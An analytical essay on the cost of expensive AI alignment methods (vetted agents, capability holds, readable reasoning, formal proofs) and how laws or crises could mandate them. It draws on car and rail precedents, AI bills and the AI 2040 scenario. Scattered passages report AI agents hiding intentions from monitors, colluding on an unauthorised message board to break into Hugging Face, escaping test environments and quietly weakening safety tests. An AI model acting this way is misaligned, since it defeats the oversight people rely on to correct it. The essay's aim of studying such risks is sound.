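The saving depends on correctly identifying the critical 0.1% of actions. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 1,000 are critical, and an automatic filter decides which ones go to the expensive agent. If the filter catches 95% of the critical actions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, the expensive agent gets 950 critical actions and 9,990 harmless ones. The tax is now 108%, mostly from harmless actions, and 50 critical actions a day still go to an ordinary agent. A second filter for the flagged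 actions would reduce the cost, much as Anthropic's two-stage classifiers did, but it wouldn't catch the 50 that the first filter missed.

The fraction *p* also has to measure the share of compute rather than the share of actions. If critical tasks are ten times as long as ordinary ones, 0.1% of the actions account for about 1% of the compute, and the tax is closer to 98%.

Companies can make the sorting easier by redesigning the work. If only one system can release a new model, they don't need a filter to recognise a release. This is harder when damage builds up gradually. An agent could weaken a safety test a little in each of a hundred routine edits, none of which would look critical by itself.

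Companies could begin using such agents fairly soon, since they already know how to restrict access and spend more compute on a task. But the multiplier of 100 is an assumption, and there is no agreed standard for vetting an agent or agreed list of tasks that require a vetted one. Having people also approve each critical action would add labor costs. The vetting also has to work, because an expensive agent that shares the ordinary agent's hidden faults would provide very little extra safety.

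### Holding capability still

A developer can also stop making its models more capable to give safety research time to catch up, as the AI 2040 plan proposes. Nearly all of the cost comes from delay, because the developer can keep selling its current models but loses whatever the next one would have earned. If that is 10 a month, a year's hold costs 120, plus the profit from any customers who leave for a rival that carries on. A hold costs each developer less when every developer holds, because none of them loses customers to such a rival, but the public still waits longer for the benefits of better systems.

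Holding AI capability constant is hard to define because a developer can make a system more capable without changing the model's weights, by giving it better tools, more agents to work with or more inference compute. A rule that covered only training would slow progress without stopping it, and a rule about capability itself would need tests that keep working as systems improve.

During the hold, researchers could study existing models, and the developer could give them computing power that it would otherwise have spent on training. But some faults may appear only in more capable models, which nobody would be building. The developer also needs to decide in advance what evidence would end the hold. Otherwise it may lift the hold when it runs out of money or patience, regardless of what the researchers have found. If they do find a solution, using it may carry a tax of its own, in addition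 to the delay.

Delaying a model is the most readily available of the expensive methods because nothing has to be invented first. Anthropic's promise to delay a very capable model when the company has a clear lead may be the closest thing to a written version of this method. The promise covers one company in limited circumstances, and that company judges whether its own safety case is strong enough.

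### From a prototype to a usable rule

A safety method that works in a laboratory needs much more work before a government could require it. For example, a rule might require models to reason readably. Researchers already have a prototype, but they still have to test it on models as large as those that companies sell and on the long, messy tasks that customers give them. Those tests should produce a cost estimate, so that lawmakers know roughly what they are imposing and companies can't easily exaggerate the burden.

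The rule also needs a written specification, since "readable" is vague. Emmons and colleagues' definitions of legibility and coverage would be a reasonable start. A compliance test would then determine whether a model passes or fails under those definitions. Emmons and colleagues published the full instructions for their AI judge, so a regulator could run the same judge using any capable language model.

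If a regulator set the pass mark at 3.6 on the science questions, Anwar and colleagues' original model would pass with 3.794. After 100 steps of training for brevity it would barely pass with 3.617, and after 200 steps it would fail with 3.480. The repair recovered 56.3% of the loss, which would raise the score to about 3.66, enough to pass again.

The example also shows that the regulator would still have much work to do. A different judge might give different scores, so the rule would have to specify the judge as well as the pass mark. Companies might train their models to score well with that judge. Emmons and colleagues say that their measure should accompany, not replace, tests on models deliberately trying to evade a monitor. A regulator would need trained staff to design those tests and recognise when a good score is misleading.

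| Method | What people have tried | What they know about the cost | What a rule would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical guarantees | Proofs about software, and attacks on proved components in real vehicles | Research budgets | Specifications for general-purpose AI |
| Readable reasoning | Measurements on leading models and one repair experiment | Extra tokens for that one model | A test that evasive models can't fool |
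| Vetted agents | Restricted access to money and data in ordinary business | Arithmetic with assumed numbers | A vetting standard and a list of critical tasks |
| Holding capability still | Conditional promises to delay | Lost revenue, which depends on the length | A measure of capability and a condition for ending the hold |

Mathematical guarantees have by far the best compliance test, because a small program can check a proof regardless of how the company found it. The inspector still has to understand the specification. Ammann expects people to focus more on specifications as AI takes over the proving, and ARIA is funding tools that would show reviewers hidden assumptions and awkward cases. The inspector also needs good evidence that the proof applies to the system the company actually runs. If the system is a trade secret, the company has to show this without revealing the details, and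 researchers have not yet adapted existing techniques for doing so to systems this large.

Preparation helps even before a method is complete. A regulator and a company that had already rehearsed an expensive method could reuse code and data, as OpenAI did with RLHF after GPT-3, which would lower the time-to-deployment tax when the rule took effect.

### Paying for expensive checks once

A developer that can't afford to run an expensive check on every task may be able to afford it during training, where it is a fixed development cost. Suppose a check costs 100 times as much as an ordinary task. Running it on 10,000 examples costs as much as a million ordinary tasks. If the developer uses the results to train a cheap model, and that model then carries out a billion tasks, the checks add only 0.1% to the total cost.

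The cheap model may not learn what the developer intended. It may handle familiar cases well but fail on tasks that were missing from the 10,000. It may also learn to satisfy the check without behaving properly, as OpenAI's coding agents did when they learned to hide their intentions from the monitor. A sensible developer would keep some expensive checks out of the training and use them only to test the finished model. Anwar and colleagues reduced the risk differently, by training without feedback from any monitor, so the model had no particular monitor to learn to fool.

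A proof checker is an unusually good source of training signals because it is so hard to fool. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that when language models write proofs, the confident nonsense they sometimes produce does little harm, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

### When AI does the proving

Kleppmann predicted that AI would make proofs about software much cheaper, and within a year there was good evidence for this. The usual comparison is with seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the central program that controls what all the others may do), which took 20 person-years to prove correct. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced that its model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries.

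The project started from existing fuzzing tests, which programmers often use to check whether a library crashes when given huge numbers of semi-random inputs. The researchers turned each test into a general statement that no input below a certain size can make the program crash, and Claude had to prove it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the size limit as 64 megabytes. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing can try only a tiny fraction of them.

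The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to the Russian technology news site OpenNET in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or roughly 33 per instruction. No human team would write that much, and none has to read it, because the checker verifies the proofs. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One, in the widely used library libexpat, let certain inputs write past the end of the memory set aside for them.

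Most of the project's 123 proofs show only that a program won't crash when someone runs it in a particular way, and such a program can still give wrong answers. The seL4 proof is stronger because it shows that the kernel does what its specification requires. The project's proofs also concern a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux. Even so, they covered compiled code that people had written without planning to prove anything about it, and that kind of work used to be too expensive for almost everyone.

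When proofs are easy to produce, the choice of specification matters more. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how an Anthropic engineer gave a model a couple of short prompts. The model wrote its own mathematical version of the company's code, then produced 16 sets of fixes for bugs in the software. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but point out that a proof about such a version doesn't establish that the code itself is correct, or that anyone chose the right property to prove. Their employer sells verification services, so it has an interest in the remaining work being difficult. Ammann, who doesn't have that interest, reaches much the same conclusion.

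None of this proves what an AI model is trying to do. The claim "this program never writes outside its own memory" has an exact meaning, and a computer can check it against the program's instructions one at a time. Nobody knows how to state "this model wants what its developers want" that precisely. A proof that the software running a model never crashes would still hold if the model were using that software to plan sabotage, because the software could carry out every calculation in the plan correctly.

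Guaranteed safe AI tries to avoid the difficulty by proving things about a system's effects rather than its aims. In the power-grid example, the controller's aims don't matter as long as the frequency stays within the limits. This works when people can list the harms in advance and model how they would happen, which is realistic for a grid but much less so for an assistant that talks to millions of people about all kinds of subjects. Proofs about ordinary software can still help with a badly behaved model. Some of ARIA's new projects aim to prove the security of systems for containing AI agents, and a containment system with no faults would hold whatever the agent's aims were.

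Ammann's approach to making safety cheaper assumes that AI can do much of the work without people having to trust it blindly, but how much it can do also depends on how reliable it is. Although a checker will catch a bad proof, a reviewer could easily miss a subtle mistake in a specification that an AI helped to write, and a misaligned AI would put a loophole there.

### Whether today's methods will fit later models

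This preparation could be wasted if AI changes enough before the methods are needed. Readable reasoning is most at risk, because it depends on models continuing to think in words. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's safety report on its model Astra, which describes the model's reasoning as less revealing of misbehaviour than that of earlier models. The post predicts that within a year this kind of monitoring will very probably be unable to do the job it does now. If that forecast is right, a regulator that spent the year writing a detailed test of readability might finish just as the test stopped being useful.

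ARIA has already abandoned one plan because of rapid AI progress. Its Safeguarded AI programme was going to fund a dedicated team to develop the machine-learning abilities that its methods needed, but it cancelled the funding competition late in 2025, shortly before applications closed. The programme's leaders had looked at the last four or five leading models and concluded that ordinary AI progress would soon supply many of those abilities anyway (ARIA, 2025). A team hired two years earlier might have spent much of its time building abilities that were about to become available to everyone.

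This example supports the case for preparation about as much as it weakens it. Progress removed the need to build special AI for writing proofs, but it made the proof tools more useful, and ARIA moved the money to them. The parts of a method go out of date at different speeds. A proof checker works the same way whichever model wrote the proof. A list of tasks that only vetted agents may do will probably outlast the agents, and a hold on capability doesn't depend on how the models work, although measuring their capability might. Researchers who want their work to last can prioritize these longer-lasting parts and redo the rest for each new generation of models.

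The cost estimate should include the repeated work. That work will not keep every method usable, since a new kind of model may need a different technique, as Leike warned about RLHF.

A safety method can also become too expensive even though it still works. Suppose a developer finds a model design that does the same work with half the compute but doesn't write out its reasoning. A rule requiring readable reasoning would still protect people as well as before, but complying with it would now double the developer's compute bill, whereas before it required only a few extra tokens.

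## How a law or a crisis could impose an expensive method

A mandate can fail at any of several stages. A frightening incident changes little until people demand a remedy, and a legislature or regulator then has to turn that demand into a legal instrument, such as a statute or a licence condition. Officials have to specify what developers must do, choose a test that shows whether they have done it, and penalise those who haven't.

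| Stage | What a prepared method supplies | How the attempt can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Nothing, unless it includes monitoring that notices the event | Nobody notices, or the harm is too great to recover from |
| Political demand | A remedy that campaigners can name | Attention moves on |
| Legal instrument | A cost estimate and draft text | Lawmakers leave out the expensive part |
| Technical requirement | A specification | The law asks for "safety" and lets companies define it |
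| Compliance test | A pass mark and people who can apply it | Companies pass without becoming safer |
| Enforcement | Evidence that companies can comply | The regulator keeps extending the deadline |

Preparation shortens some of these stages much more than others, as two American laws illustrate.

### Catalytic converters

President Nixon signed the Clean Air Act Amendments on 31 December 1970. The law required emission cuts that no car then on sale came close to achieving. Cars of the 1975 model year had to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel than 1970 models, and 1976 models had to make a similar cut in nitrogen oxides.

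The law let carmakers choose how to do it. Their best option was the catalytic converter, a canister in the exhaust system where platinum and similar metals help the remaining pollutants burn. The engineer Eugene Houdry had patented one in the 1950s, but the lead that refiners added to petrol soon ruined the metals. The method became usable only when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made large filling stations sell unleaded petrol from July 1974.

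Lee Iacocca of Ford had warned that the bill could stop car production after the start of 1975. In 1972 carmakers asked for the extra year that the law allowed, and the EPA refused. A federal appeals court told the agency to reconsider in February 1973, largely because it thought wrongly refusing the delay could do far more damage than wrongly granting it. The EPA then granted the extra year and set weaker interim limits. Even to meet these, carmakers put converters on most new American cars in the 1975 model year, which went on sale less than four years after Nixon signed the law.

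Congress and the EPA postponed the full limits several more times. The limit on unburnt fuel took effect with 1980 models, five years late, and the limit on carbon monoxide with 1981 models, six years late. Congress also relaxed the limit on nitrogen oxides.

The converter added very roughly $100 to $300 to the price of a car. Drivers recovered some of that by using less fuel. Carmakers had met earlier limits partly by tuning engines in ways that wasted fuel, and with a converter cleaning the exhaust, they could tune for economy again.

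Congress could set a target without choosing a device because the EPA could measure the result. A technician ran the car through a standard driving pattern on rollers, collected the exhaust and measured the pollutants in grams per mile. Honda met the original 1975 limits with a new engine design, without a catalytic converter. Enforcement was weak because the EPA's strongest penalty was to refuse to certify a company's cars, and it could hardly do that to nearly the whole American industry at once.

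### Positive train control

Positive train control brakes a train automatically if its driver doesn't brake in time. A computer on the locomotive tracks the train's position, receives the signals ahead by radio and calculates the train's stopping distance. A train moving at 20 metres a second that can slow by 0.2 metres a second every second needs a kilometre to stop. If the driver hasn't braked by the time the train is that far from where it must stop, the computer applies the brakes.

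The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American rail accidents, had recommended systems of this kind since 1970, almost forty years before a law required them. Amtrak ran one on part of its network, and a large freight railway had tested another, but most railways declined to pay for such a high-tax method. The railway regulator later estimated that a mandate would cost about twenty times the value of its safety benefits.

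On 12 September 2008 a commuter train in Chatsworth, California, passed a red signal and hit a freight train head-on, killing 25 people. The driver had been texting. Thirty-four days later, President Bush signed the Rail Safety Improvement Act, which gave railways until the end of 2015 to install positive train control on the main lines that carried passengers or the most poisonous cargoes. Congress could act that quickly because investigators had spent decades describing the remedy and had listed in their reports the crashes it would have prevented.

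Installation was much slower. Locomotives often run on other companies' lines, so every railway's equipment had to work with everyone else's, and nobody had agreed on a common standard or set aside enough radio spectrum. In 2015 several railways said they would stop carrying passengers and poisonous chemicals rather than break the law. Congress moved the deadline to 2018, with up to two more years for railways that had made enough progress. In December 2017, during the extension, a passenger train took a 30-mile-an-hour bend near DuPont, Washington, at almost 80, and three people died. In the last days of 2020, five years late, the regulator announced that the system was working on all of the nearly 58,000 miles required. Freight railways alone had spent more than $10 billion.

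Having the technology ready therefore sped up the law but not the installation. The railways had prototypes but lacked the shared standards and suppliers needed to use them everywhere. The episode also suggests that a crisis can raise *M*, the highest tax a mandate could impose, far above what officials would have justified by comparing costs and benefits.

### How AI differs from cars and trains

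Twelve years is a long time in AI. In 2014 nobody had built a large language model. But installation should be much quicker, since a developer can update every copy of a model it runs within days and has no track to equip. Long delays are more likely to come earlier, while researchers look for a method that works and officials decide how to test it.

Foreign rivals also matter more for AI than they did for railways or cars. A railway can't move its track abroad, and the EPA could apply the same limits to imported cars as to American ones. But a foreign AI developer can serve customers over the internet or publish its model for anyone to download. Even if no American used the model, an accident with it could still harm Americans.

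The biggest difference is that AI has no agreed test of success. Regulators can measure a car's exhaust or check whether a train stops at a signal, but nobody has a comparable way to measure whether a model is trying to do what its developers want. Even a good test can fail if the system being tested can detect it. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could detect an emissions test and reduce pollution only during the test. Volkswagen's engineers had to write that software, but a capable AI model might learn to behave differently during tests without anyone programming it to.

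### What state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers of advanced AI to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 has similar rules and takes effect at the same time. It is also the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028 (law firm Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

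None of the three requires a particular alignment method. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces this approach to the controversy over SB 1047, an earlier California bill, after which state legislators emphasized transparency more and liability less. Under the newer laws, a company has to explain in its framework how it assesses and reduces risk, but it decides what to put in the framework. Leading developers already had voluntary policies of this kind, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on making companies implement and publish them.

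The laws therefore mostly codify existing practice, and cheap methods are likely to become the basis of later rules. Companies describe in their frameworks what they already do. Auditors will compare companies with one another, and a regulator looking for a minimum standard will find the methods that most of them use. This can do good by extending a cheap method to a developer that would never have chosen it. But it gives companies little reason to promise anything expensive, because a company that promises more is more likely to get into trouble for breaking a promise.

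The fines are also small compared with the cost of a high-tax method. Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on compute and has promised to use a method that adds 1% to that bill. Dropping the method would save $10 million a year, ten times New York's maximum fine for a first violation. A single fine of that size would not change the company's mind, though repeated fines or bad publicity might.

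A law's definitions can matter as much as its penalties. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act. Under the state laws, a critical safety incident can include a model using deceptive techniques to evade its developer's controls or monitoring. The federal draft leaves such cases out. A company that followed only the federal definition might not have to report some of the clearest evidence that its alignment methods were failing.

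### The three federal proposals

By early December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Main requirement |
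|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Independent organisations | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, and liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties |

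The draft SAFE AI Act comes closest to imposing an expensive method. It would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain specified levels of human oversight. CAISI could use these powers to halt capability growth or keep people in charge of critical tasks, and Hashim and colleagues think they would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The draft doesn't require anyone to use these powers, and CAISI would first need a way to measure how fast capabilities were growing.

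Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would apply from the middle of 2028, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. If researchers had an expensive method ready by the time the powers took effect, CAISI could require more than companies were already doing.

A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). This capability can limit the damage from a bad model without making the model behave better. It should also be fairly cheap for a company that runs its models in its own data centres.

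Whichever bill passes, someone will have to test the models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that a proposed requirement for testing before release would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with new models. The institute suggests that government testing might be faster and more independent than building a private testing industry from nothing, because there are only about five leading developers. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that AI moves too fast for fixed rules. He wants independent verifiers to compete instead, with the government holding them accountable for results. Competition might keep the tests up to date, but it could also reward verifiers who are easy to satisfy, particularly if companies can choose their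 own.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. The following month, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, which found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". It is a good test of what such an event can achieve, because it was alarming, public and clearly caused by misbehaving AI.

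Political demand came quickly. On 13 September Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, cited developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents" and asked for a law requiring independent monitors inside AI companies. Three days later, a coalition of advocacy groups including ARI wrote to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026), asking that the government, rather than the companies, set binding standards with compulsory independent audits.

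The White House chose a voluntary accord, which President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of controls: a company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an external auditor, and have independent board members oversee all of it. Companies should also ensure that their models don't hack into other systems in unintended ways, which is plainly a response to the summer's incidents. Trump called the accord morally binding and said the companies should police themselves.

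In early December the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). None of these deadlines requires the auditors to finish any work. The companies also have not settled which "critical areas" the controls must monitor, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026).

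Some companies agreed to give outsiders more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR staff would have access similar to employees', and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with four outside organisations, including METR. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable. If the state wins, developers will have a stronger financial reason to isolate their agents properly, whatever Congress does.

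The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released an outline on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs complaining that models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Senator Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act two weeks later. Not all the activity in Congress began with the break-in, though. *Congress moves at tech pace* recounts that representatives introduced the original FRONTIER Act on 23 July, seven weeks after releasing the draft it came from. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the shift in Washington to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities.

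By early December, the incident had helped produce demands, a voluntary accord, outside assessors, a lawsuit and bills, but no federal law, no technical requirement that went beyond general aims, and no agreed test. Five months is a short time to judge by, and nobody died. But Congress took only 34 days to act after Chatsworth, partly because it already had a specific device to require. No one could identify an equivalent for AI agents. Better isolation, which companies can do cheaply, might have stopped this attack, but no one had a tested method for removing the agents' tendency to attack. The president's opposition to regulation was another obstacle, and a finished method would not have removed it.

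### Plans A to D

If governments do act, the safety methods developers can use will depend on how much extra time that action gives them. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts possible futures by the amount of political will to address the danger.

| Plan | Who acts | Time or resources for safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | Major powers, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
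| B | The US government, which secures a lead for its own developers | 1–3 years |
| C | A leading company, which spends its lead over competitors | 2–9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company that mostly isn't interested | A limited share of the company's compute |

Under Plan E, almost nobody makes an effort. Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E.

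A method that takes 18 months to apply can fit into Plan A, and into Plan B if the lead is long enough. It is useless under Plan C, however good it is. A team working under Plan D can't delay anything and also needs methods that use little compute.

A company that can pause for only a few months has to decide when to do so. It could pause before its models become too capable to control, or continue until they are capable enough to take over the safety research and then pause to check that they can be trusted with it. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* favours the later pause under Plan C, accepting some extra risk of losing control early on in exchange for more time to make the handover safe. A company with ten years would not have to make that trade.

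Greenblatt concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D, where company staff and leaders matter most. The reasoning depends on how likely each plan is, as well as its risk. Suppose, for illustration, that Plan D has a 40% chance of happening and Plan A a 5% chance. Cutting the takeover risk under Plan D by 5 percentage points would lower the total risk by 2 points, while removing all of the 7% risk under Plan A would lower it by only 0.35 points. But making Plan A more likely could help more. If the risk under Plan D were 45%, each percentage point of probability moved from Plan D to Plan A would lower the total risk by 0.38 points, so moving six points would lower it more than the 5-point improvement to Plan D would.

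### A mandated slowdown in detail

The fullest account of how Plan A could work is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) from 2030 to 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who worked on the scenario, describes how a crisis could lead to controls on AI chips. In the scenario, several alarming incidents persuade the American government that it has lost control of events, but it won't slow down alone because it fears China. The two countries therefore agree to control the supply of AI chips together. Only a few companies design these chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors can track new ones from the factory. They trace existing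 chips through sales records, and the largest data centres are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a city. The scenario's estimate is that inspectors could find 98.5% of all existing chips.

The chips then go to licensed data centres that both countries can inspect. Monitoring equipment lets each side check that the other isn't training a forbidden model. Researchers would need another year or two to get this equipment ready, so it is clearly worth preparing early.

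In the story, the countries also set a limit on AI capability and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they hold it at about the level of the best human experts. Companies run AI systems at that level inside secure data centres and use them for alignment research, without assuming that the systems are trustworthy. Other AI models monitor everything the systems do, people review anything suspicious, and developers keep the systems' reasoning readable because they are no longer racing. Around 2040, once the governments are confident that they have aligned systems, they let AI progress further.

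This plan combines several of the expensive methods that researchers have proposed. Its authors would not wait longer because the deal might collapse. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports their estimate that the deal has about a 48% chance of failing within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 6% a year, and the chance of failure within twenty years would be 73%. A country could also be training a dangerous system on the 1.5% of chips that inspectors missed, and the plan's authors calculate that this would take more than a decade to become decisive.

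Friedman mainly criticizes the plan for solving the inspection problem better than the bargaining problem. It wins China over by offering access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to accept. But if the deal preserved a large American lead, Beijing would see it as a way to hold China back. The objection is serious because both governments could fully believe in the danger and still disagree about who should give up what.

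*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects to how the scenario decides what to forbid. In the scenario, after inspectors expose a risky way of training AI, countries ban it if enough of them, weighted by bargaining power, consider it unsafe. Countries must therefore negotiate the compliance test, and a method prepared in advance would have helped them. *Plan A by AI 2040* adds that the deal has to start while AI is still weak at catching cheating, though better AI should eventually make this much easier.

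Other critics think the plan restrains the wrong thing. One reader who replied to the AI Futures Project expects researchers to discover an algorithm efficient enough to make superintelligence possible on modest hardware, and wants governments to restrict the sharing of AI research. The plan is meant to slow progress in algorithms, but it also requires the leading developers to publish how they train their models so that everyone can check them for danger. A member of the project's team answered that banning researchers from talking to one another would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another commenter would limit the chip supply more severely and let algorithms improve, and thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years.

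*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes critics from both ends of the debate. The journalist Timothy Lee finds the scenario implausible because he doubts superintelligence would be nearly as powerful as the authors assume. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, fears that people working with AI on alignment will persuade themselves of wrong answers and carry on. He would prefer a complete shutdown, which the scenario calls Plan S, but he hopes an attempt at Plan A might convince world leaders to switch to it.

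The authors don't expect governments to follow their advice. Friedman reports that they put the chance at 3–15%, while Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, puts it at 5–20% in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. In the same interview, which Rodriguez and Cox (2026) also summarise, Kokotajlo favours starting with domestic regulation, including limits on how much compute a company may use. Domestic rules would leave China free to carry on, but they would let a government test the inspections before a treaty depended on them.

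Negotiators can use parts of a plan even if nobody adopts all of it. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a complete draft treaty with commentary. The paper acknowledges that the treaty would give up America's lead in AI, risk exposing sensitive information and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Negotiators in a crisis would probably change most of the draft, but they could start with a text whose problems were already known.

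### Paying for the research before a crisis

Somebody has to pay for this preparation while the public isn't very interested. In March 2025, Fox (2025) predicted in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* that a "wake-up moment" would probably come within one to three years. It might be an accident, a wave of job losses or something nobody expected. Until then, Fox argued, politicians had little to gain from costly safety rules, but they might agree to pay for research.

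AI companies have a reason to make later regulation difficult. If banks, armies and power companies come to depend on a company's models, the company can bargain from a stronger position when the public becomes alarmed. Dependence therefore lowers *M* even as alarm raises it. A government that hasn't prepared may have the votes for a mandate but be unable to do without the systems that violate it, much as the EPA couldn't stop Detroit's carmakers from making cars.

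Fox proposed a Global Alignment Fund, which governments would pay for at first. He estimated that worldwide spending on alignment was less than $400 million a year, or about 0.3% of what venture capitalists had put into AI start-ups in 2024. The eleven countries that had set up or promised AI safety institutes have a combined GDP of about $60 trillion. If they spend 3% of that on research and development, and governments provide a fifth of the money, public research budgets total $360 billion. One per cent of this would be $3.6 billion, nine times Fox's estimate of existing spending.

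The figures are rough, as Fox says, and nine times the money would not buy nine times the progress if there weren't enough good researchers to hire. But the fund needs much less political will than a mandate does, and countries without leading AI companies could join. Even a failure would be informative, because governments that had paid for a serious attempt at alignment would then have a much better reason to consider a slowdown.

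The break-in at Hugging Face came sixteen months after Fox's article, within his window. Governments had not created a fund on that scale by then, and the demands that followed the break-in were mostly for audits, reports and government powers. Companies have little reason to do less glamorous work, such as setting common standards and running trials on full-sized systems, for a method they hope never to use. A fund could still pay for this work, which positive train control lacked in 2008.

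## Which assumptions about difficulty and government favour each strategy

How hard it is to align very capable AI is a separate question from how governments will respond. Carlsmith's *Paths and waystations in AI safety* distinguishes the technical "problem profile" from civilisation's capacity to respond to it. People can be pessimistic about one and hopeful about the other, and the best strategy depends on both.

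### How the required tax changes with capability

Some people hope that researchers will solve alignment, after which nobody will need to spend much on it. Others expect developers to keep spending extra on safety, a "tax", for as long as they build AI. In 2024 the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt showed how both views could be special cases of what he called a safety tax function, which gives the required tax at each level of capability.

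Fire-resistant materials are close to a permanent solution. They protect buildings much larger than their inventors had in mind, and they cost little compared with the building. Computer security needs continual work, because new software gives attackers new ways in. Many problems fall in between, because the main difficulty has a solution but a small ongoing cost remains.

To calculate the tax, Cotton-Barratt compares everything developers have spent on capability with everything they need to have spent on safety by the same point. Suppose the figures for some technology look like this:

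| Spent on capability so far | Safety spending needed by then | Required tax |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 5% |
| 200 | 80 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

The tax peaks at 40%, but the burden at the time is heavier. While developers spend their second 100 on capability, they also need to spend 75 on safety, or 43% of all the new money. While they spend the next 800 on capability, they need to spend only 20 more on safety.

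Cotton-Barratt thinks the height of the peak matters most. A peak of 0.1% should be fairly easy to cope with, while a peak at which safety costs a thousand times as much as capability would take extraordinary coordination. A sudden rise is harder to handle than a gradual one because governments and companies have less time to agree on who pays. The length of the peak matters too, since people may accept a burden for two years but not for twenty. The long-run level also has to be low enough to be sustainable through many years of competition.

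The shape of the curve affects which strategy makes sense. If the peak is high but short, a temporary mandate could get developers through it, and cheap methods could be enough afterwards. If the long-run level stays above what the least cautious developer will accept, the mandate has to be permanent. If even the peak is below what that developer will accept, no mandate is needed.

The curve also depends on how much risk people will tolerate. For a well-understood problem, such as protecting a machine against random faults, getting from a 1% risk to a 0.1% risk may take only a little more redundancy. Nobody understands AI alignment that well, so the curves for those two levels of risk could be far apart. Two people could then agree about every method and still disagree about the required tax, because one tolerates more risk than the other.

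### Why the peak may come after human-level AI

Cotton-Barratt expects the peak to come when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent, meaning better than people at many important things but not yet overwhelmingly so.

He thinks an AI about as clever as a person would have few ways to cause a permanent catastrophe. It would struggle to build its own power base, or to run a leading AI laboratory in secret, because that takes enormous computing power. It could try to hide inside an existing company and steer the company's work, but the company could look for this and shut the system down. To avoid that, the AI would need to know far more than its overseers about what was going on.

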